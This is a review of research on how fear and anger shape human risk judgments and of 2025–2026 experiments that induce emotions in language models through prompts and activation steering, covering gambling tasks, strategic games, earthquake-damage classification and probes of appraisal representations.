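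Both groups recalled sadness, so the result can't be due to anger making people want to blame or fight someone. But people who don't understand why they are sad may also feel less in control. The researchers checked that the groups differed in certainty and not in attention, but they did not check whether the groups differed in how much control they felt.

Another of their experiments tested whether uncertainty carries over to the new task. Students recalled something frightening or infuriating, listened to either Pharrell Williams's "Happy" or an unpleasant atonal piece, and predicted how much they would like it the following week. The frightened students made more extreme predictions than the angry ones. They also found the prediction task more uncertain, and this statistically accounted for the difference in predictions.

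However, participants rated the task's uncertainty after making their predictions. Among those who heard "Happy", these ratings had a standardised weight of 0.91 on predicted liking. That is very high for a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.79, so the two sets of answers may not have measured different things.

The experiments also concern how much people will like something, not how likely it is. Uncertainty made a pleasant experience look better, whereas in the framework's account of risk it makes the future look worse. Uncertainty could make a woman waiting to hear about a job both more excited about it and less confident of getting it. The results support the first step, from an emotion to an appraisal of something new, but do not test the step from that appraisal to a risk estimate.

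### Stepping back from fear

In the second study of *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, 470 people imagined a set of risky decisions as happening either right in front of them or very far away. More fearful people tended to choose the safer option when the situation seemed near and the riskier one when it seemed far. Neither tendency was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Distance did not detectably change the link between anger and risk-taking.

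The researchers suggest that distance might work by reducing the uncertainty that comes with fear. But they did not measure appraisals, so their results fit equally well with the idea that distance weakens the emotion itself.

The lack of appraisal ratings matters more in the third study, in which induced fear and anger led to almost identical risk estimates. The induction had clearly worked. Among participants who did not distance themselves from their feelings, the frightened group rated its fear at 5.30 out of 7 and its anger at 3.16, while the angry group rated its fear at 3.91 and its anger at 5.58. But without appraisal ratings, we can't tell whether the emotions left people's sense of certainty and control unchanged, or changed it without affecting the risk estimates.

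Another possibility is that anger has a different effect when it is about the risk itself. The frightening story was about people losing their jobs in the pandemic, and the infuriating one was about companies mistreating their employees. Several of the events that participants then judged also concerned work, such as being unable to find a job for six months, so their emotions were partly integral to the judgment.

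### Anger about the risk itself

Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, pooled eight experiments with 5,336 participants. They kept the method of inducing fear or anger the same and varied whether participants judged a risk related to the source of the emotion. For example, a man angry about contaminated tap water might estimate his chance of getting ill from the water (integral anger) or of being in a car accident (incidental anger). Incidental anger lowered perceived risk, while integral anger raised it. Where integral and incidental emotions shifted judgments in the same direction, the integral ones had larger effects.

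The incidental anger result considerably strengthens the case that inducing anger lowers perceived risk. That case otherwise depends mainly on Study 4 and the national experiment after September 11. The integral anger result is harder to reconcile with *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, in which people angry about the attacks gave lower estimates of the risk of terrorism. That study had no neutral group, which could explain the conflict, but in Fischhoff and colleagues' later experiment angry people also gave lower estimates than those in a neutral group.

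The framework could accommodate the reversal if the effect of certainty depends on what people are certain of. The man with contaminated water may be sure that the company poisoned it and will do so again, which should raise his estimate of the danger. On the road, the same anger might only make him feel that things are predictable and under control.

Another possibility is that an emotion's unpleasantness counts for more when the emotion is about the risk. Suppose that in the toy model the appraisal weight stays at 5 but the valence weight rises from 2 to 7 for integral emotions. Anger then raises the estimate by 2 points instead of lowering it by 3, which reproduces the reversal, and fear raises it by 12 points instead of 7.

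Both accounts are easy to construct afterwards. The framework does not specify in advance that the valence weight should rise, or what an angry person will be certain about. A simpler explanation is that whatever made the man angry about his water also reminded him that water can be dangerous. To test the first account, researchers could ask angry people how sure they are that the harm will continue, then reassure half of them that it has stopped. If certainty of harm explains the reversal, the reassured group's estimates should fall even if they are just as angry with the company.

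### Anger as an impulse to approach

Some psychologists explain the difference between fear and anger by what each makes people want to do. Fear makes people want to get away from a threat, while anger makes them want to go towards it and deal with it. An angry gambler might take a bet because she feels an urge to act, whatever she thinks of her chances. Beisswingert and colleagues use both this idea and the framework to explain why their angry students took more risks, so their result can't help us choose between the two explanations.

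The two explanations differ more clearly for risk estimates. Someone estimating national stroke deaths has nothing to approach or avoid, so it is not obvious why an urge to act should change their estimate. The finding that incidental anger lowers perceived risk therefore fits the framework better, at least for risks people can do nothing about.

Hope draws people towards something they want, so an approach account groups hopeful people with happy ones instead of fearful ones. That is consistent with the failure of the prediction about hope in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, though the paper's questionnaire may not have measured hope.

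*Emotion, decision, and risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) also helps separate the explanations by comparing lotteries with bets that depended on another person's choice. Frightened participants were more cautious than angry ones about the lotteries, but less cautious about betting on people. If anger just made people readier to act, it should have encouraged both kinds of bet. The reversal makes more sense if angry people see others as in control and expect them to behave badly. It doesn't support the other reading of the control appraisal, that anger makes people feel in control themselves. The reversal could also reflect hostility, since angry people may not want to rely on a stranger whatever they think of the odds.

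### Arousal

Fear and anger are both highly arousing, so arousal alone should not make their effects on judgment differ unless one is more intense. Arousal could still explain part of fear's effect. In an experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* (2016), an unrelated stressful task raised people's blood pressure and made them feel worse, and they then judged a risky situation to be more dangerous. Because the task changed both bodily arousal and mood, the experiment does not show which one affected their judgment.

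If a frightening film is more arousing than an infuriating one, the frightened group might give higher estimates for that reason alone. Researchers can control for this by matching the groups on arousal. But arousal doesn't easily explain how anger could lower estimates below those of people in a neutral state, because angry people are more aroused than neutral people.

### Emotions as preparation for action

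David Matsumoto and Matthew Wilson (2022) reverse the usual prediction, arguing that emotions in general should increase risk-taking because they all prepare people to act. In their action-priming perspective, each emotion prepares the body and mind for a particular kind of action. Fear prepares people to avoid harm, sadness to recover resources and call for help, anger to remove obstacles, and disgust to expel something contaminated.

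One hypothesis is that fear and sadness increase risk-taking most. Someone who feels threatened or has suffered a loss may take a risk to recover, or because she feels she has little left to lose. Anger and disgust narrow attention to one target, so the risks they encourage should be more measured. This reasoning is somewhat loose, since a need to avoid harm could just as easily make people cautious, but it leads to a clear prediction that fear will produce more risk-taking than anger.

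The table shows where the explanations diverge.

| | Certainty and control | Approach and avoidance | Arousal | Action priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger's effect on an estimate of stroke deaths | Lower | No clear prediction | Higher, like fear | No clear prediction |
| Fear compared with anger in a gamble | Fear safer | Fear safer | Similar, if equally arousing | Fear riskier |
| Anger's effect on a bet on a stranger | Safer, if others seem in control and hostile | Riskier | Same as for a lottery | No clear prediction |
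| Hope compared with happiness on an ambiguous risk | Hope more pessimistic | Similar | Depends on intensity | No clear prediction |

### What happened with the balloons

Matsumoto and Wilson, in *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior* (2023), tested their prediction with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Players earn points each time they pump an on-screen balloon but lose that balloon's points if it bursts, and they don't know when it will. In the first study, 236 students looked at pictures meant to induce one of five emotions or a neutral state, then played with ten balloons.

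The fear and sadness groups together pumped more than the anger and disgust groups together, which is the opposite of what the appraisal-tendency framework predicts for fear and anger. But much of the difference comes from the disgust group, whose members averaged 81 pumps in total, compared with 90 in the neutral group, 96 in the anger group and 108 in the fear group. The gap between the fear and anger groups is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

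The fear pictures were also not very frightening. They raised fear by 0.25 standard deviations and surprise by 1.00, so "surprised" describes that group better than "afraid". In a second study with 325 students, the balloons burst sooner and most of the differences disappeared. When the researchers kept only the students who felt more of the intended emotion after the pictures, the anger and disgust groups pumped slightly more than the fear and sadness groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

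The studies also contain some evidence against the framework's explanation. After the game, students rated how uncertain, ambiguous, difficult and risky the tasks had been, and how much the tasks had made them hesitate. These ratings did not differ between the emotions in either study, although fear should have made the game seem more uncertain than anger did. In the second study, students who gave higher ratings took more risks, the opposite of what the framework predicts. However, someone who has just burst several balloons may rate the game as risky for that reason, so ratings made before the first balloon would be a better test.

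Neither study found any effect of emotion on the first balloon. This is a problem for any explanation based on carry-over, including Matsumoto and Wilson's own, because the emotion should be strongest just after the pictures. The later differences may depend on how people in different moods responded when balloons burst.

Other researchers got different results with the same game. According to Harvard Gazette (2025), angry men in Ferrer and Lerner's experiments took bigger risks than angry women or men in a neutral state, and they earned more. In *Manipulating Anger Does Not Affect Risky Decision Making*, Buelow induced anger in college students and found no effect on a set of tasks that included the balloon game.

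In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking*, Ferrer and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for why anger affects risk taking differently in men and women. They argue that anger moves both sexes to stop someone from wronging them, but that fighting has had less serious consequences for men because of physical differences and women's role in protecting offspring. Certainty and control predict a sex difference only if anger changes men's appraisals more than women's, which researchers could check by asking angry men and women how certain and in control they feel.

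### Were the people who saw the faces angry or afraid?

*Fear and Anger have Opposite Effects on Risk Seeking* reports one of the clearest contrasts between the two emotions, though its experiment did very little to induce them. In each trial, students received an imaginary sum, such as €50, and saw a photograph of a fearful or angry face for three seconds. A control group saw no face. All the students then chose between a gamble for the whole sum and a sure amount. With €50, for example, the task described the same sure amount either as keeping €20 or as losing €30.

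| Percentage of choices for the gamble | Fearful faces | No faces | Angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option presented as money kept | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Sure option presented as money lost | 58% | 51% | 58% |

When the sure option was money to keep, fearful and angry faces shifted choices in opposite directions from the control group. With about 20 students in each group, the gap between fear and anger is large enough to be convincing, but the shifts from the control group are less certain. The shift for fear (t = 1.78) is significant only on a one-tailed test.

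The effects of fear and anger did not reliably differ when the sure option was to lose money. The framework doesn't readily explain this, since Lerner and Keltner expected a difference in both versions. An approach account doesn't readily explain it either. The researchers suggest that people dislike a sure loss so much that a photograph can't change their choice.

It is also unclear whether the students felt anything, because the researchers did not ask them about their mood. Instead, they showed the same faces to a separate group of 26 people, who rated their feelings before and after on a ten-point scale. Fearful faces raised average fear from 1.4 to 3.5 without significantly raising anger, and angry faces raised average anger from 2 to 3 without raising fear. So the faces can mildly induce the matching emotion in people who are only looking at them. The students plausibly felt something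 similar while gambling, but they were busy with 70 trials and may have paid the faces little attention.

The faces could also have affected choices without changing the students' emotions. In *Social Perception of Risk-Taking Willingness as a Function of Expressions of Emotions* (2021), viewers judged people who looked angry to be more willing to take risks than people who looked sad. An angry face might therefore make a student think of boldness and find the gamble more appealing. But viewers mostly rated angry people as no more willing to take risks than people with neutral expressions, so this would help explain a gap between two emotions more than a rise above neutral.

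Another experiment, *Influence of incidental emotional content and emotional abilities on risk-taking propensity* (2026), put the faces on the balloons themselves. People took more risks with happy faces than with fearful or neutral ones. The smiles might have cheered people up or made the balloons look safe.

Researchers could ask the gamblers how they feel during the task to find out whether the faces change their feelings as well as their thoughts. The paper on the face experiment also proposes measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under emotion. This could show that a face had aroused someone, but it would not by itself show whether she felt fear or anger, since both are arousing.

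## What happens when fear or anger is induced in a language model?

Researchers induce emotions in language models by putting emotional text in the prompt or by changing the model's internal activations. They then give the model an unrelated task and compare its answers with those it gives in a neutral state. This comparison is cleaner than the same comparison in people, because researchers can restart the same model for each condition and nothing carries over from the others.

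### Prompts and steering

The simplest way to induce an emotion in a language model is with an instruction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, told models to pretend to be a human experiencing fear. Their prompt listed things a frightened person might express, such as not feeling safe and not knowing what to expect, and used an adverb to set the intensity of the fear.

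Activation steering leaves the prompt alone. Each layer of a model turns the text it has read so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. To find a fear direction, researchers can record the activations that frightening and neutral texts produce, average each set, and subtract the neutral average from the frightening one. They then add some multiple of the result while the model works on something else:

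steered activations = original activations + k × fear direction

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for frightening texts and (1, 2) for neutral ones. The fear direction is the difference, (4, 0). If a question about lotteries normally produces (2, 7), steering with k = 0.5 adds half the fear direction and gives (4, 7). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the direction may represent more than fear. For example, if the frightening texts mention hospitals more often than the neutral ones, the direction will partly represent hospitals.

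The choice of comparison texts also affects what an emotion direction captures. Tak and colleagues trained a classifier to tell emotional texts from neutral ones by their activations. Fear and anger directions obtained this way will both include the unpleasantness of those emotions. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compares texts about each emotion with texts about five others. This should remove some of the unpleasantness that fear shares with anger, sadness and disgust, leaving a direction more specific to fear.

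Prompting and steering lead to different written reasoning. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In a neutral state, it discussed interest rates and answered that it was indifferent. With a fear prompt, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend and that frightened people want security, then chose the $100. With fear steering, it wrote that it was shaking and that the user was making it panic. It also answered "$100 today", but only after losing track of the original question and repeatedly writing a different one: which option was worse. It may therefore have been naming $100 today as the worse option rather than choosing it.

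### Gambles with stated odds

The most direct comparison of fear and anger comes from a gambling task that Tak and colleagues gave mainly to Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family. They also tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They focused on models that reason in writing before they answer, because many models' choices hardly depended on the payoffs without this step.

The model chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's average payout, or expected value, was within 15% of the sure amount. For example, the model might choose between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average.

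To describe the choices, the researchers used a standard formula for how much better the gamble seems than the sure amount:

ΔU = w(p) × G^ρ − S^ρ

Here p is the chance of winning, G the prize and S the sure amount. The weight w(p) is how much the stated chance counts in the decision, and ρ describes how quickly extra money loses its value. If w(p) equals p and ρ is 1, ΔU is just the difference in expected value, $2 in the example. The chance of choosing the gamble is then

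P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔU + b))

where τ is how strongly the choice depends on the payoffs and b is a general leaning towards or away from gambling. An emotion could change either one. If it lowers b, the model needs a better gamble before it accepts. If it reduces τ to almost nothing, the payoffs stop mattering.

The weight is w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α], which equals the stated probability when α and β are both 1. Raising β to 1.3 makes a 40% chance count as about 30%, so the $55 gamble seems to be worth about $17 and the chooser takes the $20. Lowering ρ to 0.8 instead also leads the chooser to take the $20, because 0.4 × 55^0.8 is about 9.9 and 20^0.8 is about 11.0.

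In a neutral state, Qwen3-4B's fitted weights were close to the stated probabilities and its ρ was close to 1. It switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs, and even an instruction to feel mild fear stopped it from gambling. With an anger prompt, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount.

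Steering shifted choices in the same directions, but less strongly and less reliably. The steered model still gambled more as the gamble got better, which Tak and colleagues consider more human-like than refusing everything. Not all of the other models showed this contrast. In one analysis of fear, prompting separated Olmo 3's choices from its neutral ones more cleanly than steering did.

Under prompted fear, the fitted curve gave even high probabilities little weight. Steered fear mainly reduced the weight of small and moderate probabilities. ρ fell below 1 with both methods. These results don't show that fear made the model think it was less likely to win, because the question stated the odds and a lower ρ can lead to the same refusals, as in the $55 example. Qwen3-8B gambled so rarely under prompted fear that its choices did not yield a stable curve.

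Still, fear and anger shifted choices in opposite directions from a neutral baseline, which the main human experiments lacked. Valence congruence can't explain opposite shifts from two negative emotions. But a prompted model can produce them by working out how a frightened or angry character would behave. The fear prompt even included not knowing what to expect, which is the uncertainty appraisal that should accompany fear under the appraisal-tendency framework. The anger prompt listed annoyance and an urge to yell, neither of which directly describes certainty or control, so the model must have got the link between anger and gambling from somewhere else.

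This role-play can be crude. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it was better to save one life for certain or to take an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The uncertain option saves at least three people, so even a very cautious person should prefer it. With a fear prompt, the model chose to save one, explaining that someone afraid might avoid uncertainty. With an anger prompt, it chose the uncertain option.

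"Human-like" also needs some care, because findings on how fear affects people differ. Tak and colleagues use Lerner and Keltner's 2001 findings and three meta-analyses as their standard. But in the 2026 experiment with 7,000 people, induced fear had no detectable effect on choices for real money. A model that gambles less when steered towards fear therefore matches the theory more closely than it matches how those participants behaved.

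The same researchers adapted several of the human experiments on anger and sadness. Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend harsher punishments, as it does in people. But neither emotion reliably changed how much the model used stereotypes. Steering towards anger also made the model more generous with welfare payments, although angry people are less generous than sad ones. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction might mix ordinary anger at a person with moral outrage.

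### Learning the odds from experience

Tak and colleagues' prompts stated both the odds and the emotion. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models learn the odds instead. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness, and to describe it without naming the emotion. They then added the description to the conversation, as if the model were talking about itself.

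The model next played 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task. Two of the four decks pay $100 a turn but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay only $50 a turn but make money overall. The researchers compared emotional games with neutral ones, using four open models and three ways of organising an agent. The simplest agent received only a history of its results, another also wrote short reasoning steps, and a third kept a memory of lessons it had learned.

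Induced emotion had no consistent average effect on how well the agents chose. Ho and colleagues then looked more closely at anger, for which the models' self-ratings were the most consistent and also far from neutral. They counted how many different decks an agent tried in its first ten rounds. In the simplest agent, anger reduced this number by 0.85 and 0.87 standard deviations in two Qwen models, but increased it by 0.33 in GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 in Llama 3.1.

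With 18 games in each condition, increases of that size could easily be due to chance. Better evidence that the models differ comes from when an agent first chose the same deck three times in a row. Anger made this happen about 11 rounds earlier in Qwen2.5-7B (p = .0003) but delayed it by 0.85 standard deviations in GPT-oss-20b. The Qwen2.5-7B result would survive a correction for testing twelve combinations of model and agent, but the GPT-oss-20b result probably would not.

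Anger had different effects in the two models. We might expect an agent that feels certain to commit early to a deck, but then anger should have led both models to do so. The changes in exploration also did not consistently lead to better or worse choices later.

The check on the induction also limits the comparison of fear with anger, because the models rated their states only for pleasantness and arousal. These ratings can show that a model distinguishes anger from sadness, but they are poorly suited to showing that it distinguishes anger from anxiety, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Ratings of certainty and control would do this better.

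### Steering small models in games

Lin and colleagues had more than twenty small models, most with 4 billion parameters or fewer, play strategic games. Depending on the game, a player decides whether to cooperate, trust someone with money, accept an unfair offer or raise a bid. The researchers steered the models towards six emotions, including fear and anger, and compared their decisions with those made without steering. They also removed emotional wording from the options.

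They used two measures, drift and aligned drift. Drift is the size of the change in a player's answer, as a fraction of the range. If a player can choose a number from 0 to 10 and steering changes its answer from 4 to 6, the drift is 0.2. The aligned drift is +0.2 if research on people suggests that the emotion should raise the number, and −0.2 if it suggests that the emotion should lower it. A model that changes its answers a lot in random directions would have a large drift but an aligned drift near zero.

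When Llama 3.2 1B reasoned before answering, emotional steering produced an average drift of 0.393 and an aligned drift of 0.063. Steering with random directions produced an average drift of 0.401 and an aligned drift of 0.006. Most of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model at all, and only a small part from the emotion. In Qwen3-4B, the aligned drift was smaller, at 0.014 for the emotions and 0.003 for the random directions. An experiment that compares a steered model only with an unsteered one cannot separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of disturbing the model.

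Where the emotions had a consistent effect, it mostly followed valence. Happiness and surprise tended to increase trust, sharing or cooperation, while anger and disgust tended to increase avoidance or punishment.

The fear condition may also have been weak. In a separate check, the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them which of seven labels described their current emotional state. At a strength of 1, steering towards anger made "anger" the most probable label in 20 of 88 layers, while steering towards fear made "fear" the most probable label in none. At a strength of 40, steering towards fear did so in only seven. In the games, the researchers steered about a third of each model's layers at once, which could have had a larger effect.

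Games against other players are an awkward test of fear and anger. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez found that angry people took more risk than frightened people when betting on a lottery, but less when betting on another person. A model that trusts a partner less when angry might still be more willing to bet on a lottery.

### A lower threshold or better detection

A building inspector can catch more unsafe buildings in two ways. She can get better at telling dangerous cracks from harmless ones, or she can start condemning buildings on weaker evidence, in which case she will also condemn more safe ones.

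Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used this distinction to study Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model set to classify buildings as safe, restricted or unsafe from photographs taken after earthquakes. Without steering, the model labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe, but it did not give that label to any of the other 28.

Zhou obtained a fear direction from photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, after removing pictures of disasters, war and damaged buildings. This matters because a direction that partly represented rubble could raise the number of warnings without anything like fear. Signal detection theory then gives separate measures of detection and threshold:

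d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of unsafe buildings the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other buildings it flags. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better detection, and a lower c means the model flags buildings on less evidence. Zhou adjusts the rates slightly because z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

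| | Unsafe buildings flagged, out of 37 | Other buildings flagged, out of 28 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Threshold lowered directly | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%. It lowered the model's threshold for calling a building unsafe but did not improve detection. Subtracting the direction stopped the model from calling any building unsafe. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect, so the fear direction's effect was not just the result of disturbing the model.

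The apparent fall in detection is less certain than the fall in the threshold. The unsteered model raised no false alarms among 28 buildings, but its true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%, which would make its d′ only about 0.7. Even then, its threshold would be much higher than the steered model's.

For the last row of the table, Zhou instead lowered the probability at which the unsteered model called a building unsafe, until it gave as many warnings as the steered model. It caught three fewer unsafe buildings than the steered model and gave three more false alarms, a small difference in a test of this size.

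Zhou also steered the model only while it described the photographs, stopping before it gave its verdict. This reproduced 94.4% of the effect. The effect therefore seems to come from the model describing the buildings differently, rather than from it judging the same description more cautiously.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether fear makes the world look more dangerous. But Zhou did not test anger and could not use the sadness direction, because steering towards it made the model label almost every emotional photograph as sad. Without another unpleasant emotion for comparison, the result fits valence congruence as well as it fits the appraisal-tendency framework.

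### When the emotion belongs to someone else

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, gave the emotion to the person in a story instead of the model. They added phrases like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to short accounts of everyday moral conflicts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated each action's acceptability from 1 to 7, with the original account as the baseline.

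On average, pleasant emotions raised most models' ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them. The shifts were largest in Qwen-3-8B, where pleasant emotions raised ratings by 1.21 points and unpleasant ones lowered them by 1.15. Anger and disgust lowered ratings strongly. But remorse, which is unpleasant, raised them, and relief, which is pleasant, tended to lower them.

These exceptions make sense if the models were interpreting the narrator. Someone who feels remorse seems to know that she has done wrong, while someone who feels relief may have been expecting to get caught. A reader can infer this without feeling anything. So an emotion can affect a model's judgment differently from other unpleasant emotions merely because the model understands what the emotion implies about the person feeling it.

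Particular emotions are harder to compare because GPT-5.1 picked one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion to suit each situation. The researchers used all the emotions about equally often, but stories with remorse may have differed from stories with anger in other ways.

Four people rated 100 of the situations and did not show the models' overall pattern. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original accounts, 4.02 with pleasant emotions and 4.07 with unpleasant ones. Only one of the four gave higher ratings with pleasant emotions and lower ratings with unpleasant ones. With so few raters, we can learn little about people in general from this result, but it doesn't support the idea that the models were copying a strong human tendency.

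### Choices, estimates and newer models

None of the five studies had a model estimate how likely a danger was, so none repeats the human experiments on risk estimates. The table shows how they differ.

| Source | Induction | Did the prompt name the emotion? | What the model had to do | Neutral condition | Fear compared with anger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | Choose | Yes | Yes |
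| Tak and colleagues | Steering | No | Choose | Yes | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues | Imagined scene | Not in the scene itself | Choose | Yes | Anxiety and anger, with a focus on anger |
| Lin and colleagues | Steering | No | Choose | Yes | Both tested, but mostly averaged with other emotions |
| Zhou | Steering | No | Classify buildings by danger | Yes | No anger condition |
| Saim and Jiang | Emotion of a narrator | Yes | Rate moral acceptability | Yes, the original text | Both tested, but in different situations |

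The studies also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Four studies used only open models, mostly with 20 billion parameters or fewer. The newest commercial models tested were GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. Saim and Jiang tested those two on moral judgments and found that emotions changed the average rating by less than half a point. Larger models generally shifted less than smaller ones.

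Even so, the effects may not fade as models improve, because newer models tend to reason at length before answering, and this can increase the effect of an induced emotion. In Lin and colleagues' games, 18 of 23 models changed their decisions more under emotional steering when they reasoned first.

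## Do language models represent certainty and control as the theory requires?

A language model that gambles less after a fear prompt and more after an anger prompt may not do so for the reason the appraisal-tendency framework gives. If the framework's explanation applies, the model's activations should contain information about certainty and control, and its judgments of risk should depend on that information.

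Three abilities are easy to confuse here. Recognition means identifying the appraisals in a story, such as answering that another person was responsible after processing the tenant's complaint. Representation means that the model's activations contain this information and that its answers depend on it. Carry-over means that the appraisal also affects an unrelated judgment, so that the model treats strokes as more controllable after the tenant's complaint. Only carry-over is an appraisal tendency, and a model could recognise appraisals perfectly without it.

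### Finding appraisals in the activations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for appraisals inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Tak and Banayeeanzade also led the later gambling experiments. The team used 6,800 short descriptions of events that had made the writers feel a particular emotion. The writers had also rated their appraisals of the events from 1 to 5. One writer who had felt fear reported, "A housemate came at me with a knife", and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, meaning that another person was responsible for it. So fear can also involve other-agency, though that appraisal is more typical of anger.

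A linear probe is a formula that estimates such a rating from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

estimated rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

For example, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 3, activations of (4, 1) give an estimate of 4. Researchers choose the weights that work best on some of the stories, then test the formula on the rest. If it works, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that an accurate emotion probe does not show that steering along its direction will change the emotion in a model's text.

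Tak and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B which emotion each story conveyed and probed its activations just before it answered. They chose appraisals with known links to emotion, including pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, which is close to certainty. Probes for appraisals and for emotions both did poorly in the early layers, improved until about layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off. They also probed nine other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, for emotions but not appraisals, and accuracy again levelled off around the middle layers.

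The appraisal probes might be detecting emotions rather than appraisals. If angry writers gave other-agency an average rating of 4.5 and guilty writers gave it 1.5, a probe that could only distinguish anger from guilt would still estimate other-agency quite well. The analysis also included only stories for which the model and the writer named the same emotion, which makes this problem worse. A stricter test would be whether a probe can identify which of two angry writers found the event more predictable.

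### Changing an appraisal

Tak and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by changing it. They first copied activations from one story into the model's processing of another and checked whether the answer switched to the first story's emotion. Copying the output of the attention units, which gather information from earlier words, switched the answer mainly around layers 9 to 11. When the task was to name the first word of a text, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers seem to matter for emotion in particular rather than for every question about a text.

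They then steered the model along the appraisal directions, after removing from each direction the part it shared with the others. For example, if the other-agency probe had weights of (3, 4) and the pleasantness probe had weights of (1, 0), the shared part would be (3, 0), leaving (0, 4). Steering along (0, 4) would raise the other-agency estimate without changing the pleasantness estimate.

| Change in the middle layers | Effect on the emotions the model named |
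|---|---|
| More other-agency | More anger |
| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| More pleasantness | More joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| Less pleasantness and less other-agency | More guilt and fear, no anger |
| Less pleasantness and less predictability | More fear than anger |
| More pleasantness and less predictability | Surprise instead of pride |

These results fit appraisal theory well. Valence can't explain why making a story both unpleasant and unpredictable led to more fear than anger. Disturbing the model accounted for most of the change in Lin and colleagues' games, but we wouldn't expect that alone to produce this pattern. The same steering gave implausible results in the early layers and had little effect in the late ones.

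However, none of the interventions changed control, the appraisal that the 2001 mediation evidence in humans supported. The experiment also tested only recognition and representation. Changing an appraisal changed the emotion that the model attributed to a writer, but the experiment did not test carry-over, in which an emotion changes how someone appraises something else. Tak and colleagues add that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that the emotions may come first.

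### What models report about appraisals

Other researchers have tested recognition by asking models questions, with a discouraging early result. Northeastern University's *Investigating Large Language Models’ Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* quotes the abstract of a 2023 study that gave models a questionnaire about stress and coping. The models' appraisals changed over time much as people's do, but they did not show the differences along key dimensions that the theory predicted.

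Newer models have almost the opposite problem. *Too Categorical to be Human* asked 72 people and eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7, to imagine themselves in everyday situations. The prompt named the emotion to feel, and they rated each situation on the seventeen appraisal questions. A classifier trying to identify the emotion from the ratings alone scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models', where 1 is perfect. Compared with people, the models gave more similar ratings to different situations involving the same emotion, and more distinct ratings to different emotions.

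People's ratings are noisier because each situation had fewer than four human raters on average, but the researchers report that their results held when they controlled for this. The models' ratings also remained more clear-cut than people's when the prompt did not name the emotion. The difference from the 2023 study's results may not be entirely due to better models, because the two studies used different tasks.

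Such tidy ratings would make it hard to repeat the human mediation analyses with models. Researchers could give a model an anger prompt, ask how much control it feels and check whether the answer accounts for its risk estimates. But a model that gives the textbook appraisals for any emotion might report more control whether or not control affects those estimates. Its answers could therefore be weaker evidence than people's answers, even if they fit the theory better.

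Models have had more trouble inferring control from what people write. *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) evaluates GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 accounts of emotional experiences in English, French and German. Both models identified joy and anger well but had trouble with fear. Their ratings of control and power, which concern a person's ability to cope, were close to random. Many writers may not have mentioned how much control they felt, in which case human readers would have struggled too. Still, a model can learn that fear usually involves little control without being able to tell how much control a particular frightened person felt.

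In a second set of tests, both models tended to appraise situations like a person with little power and little confidence in their own abilities. If current models share this bias, their neutral responses already reflect low control, which is one of fear's appraisals. Fear would then have less room to lower their appraisals of control, and anger would have more room to raise them. A larger shift from neutral under anger would therefore not necessarily mean that anger affects models more strongly than fear.

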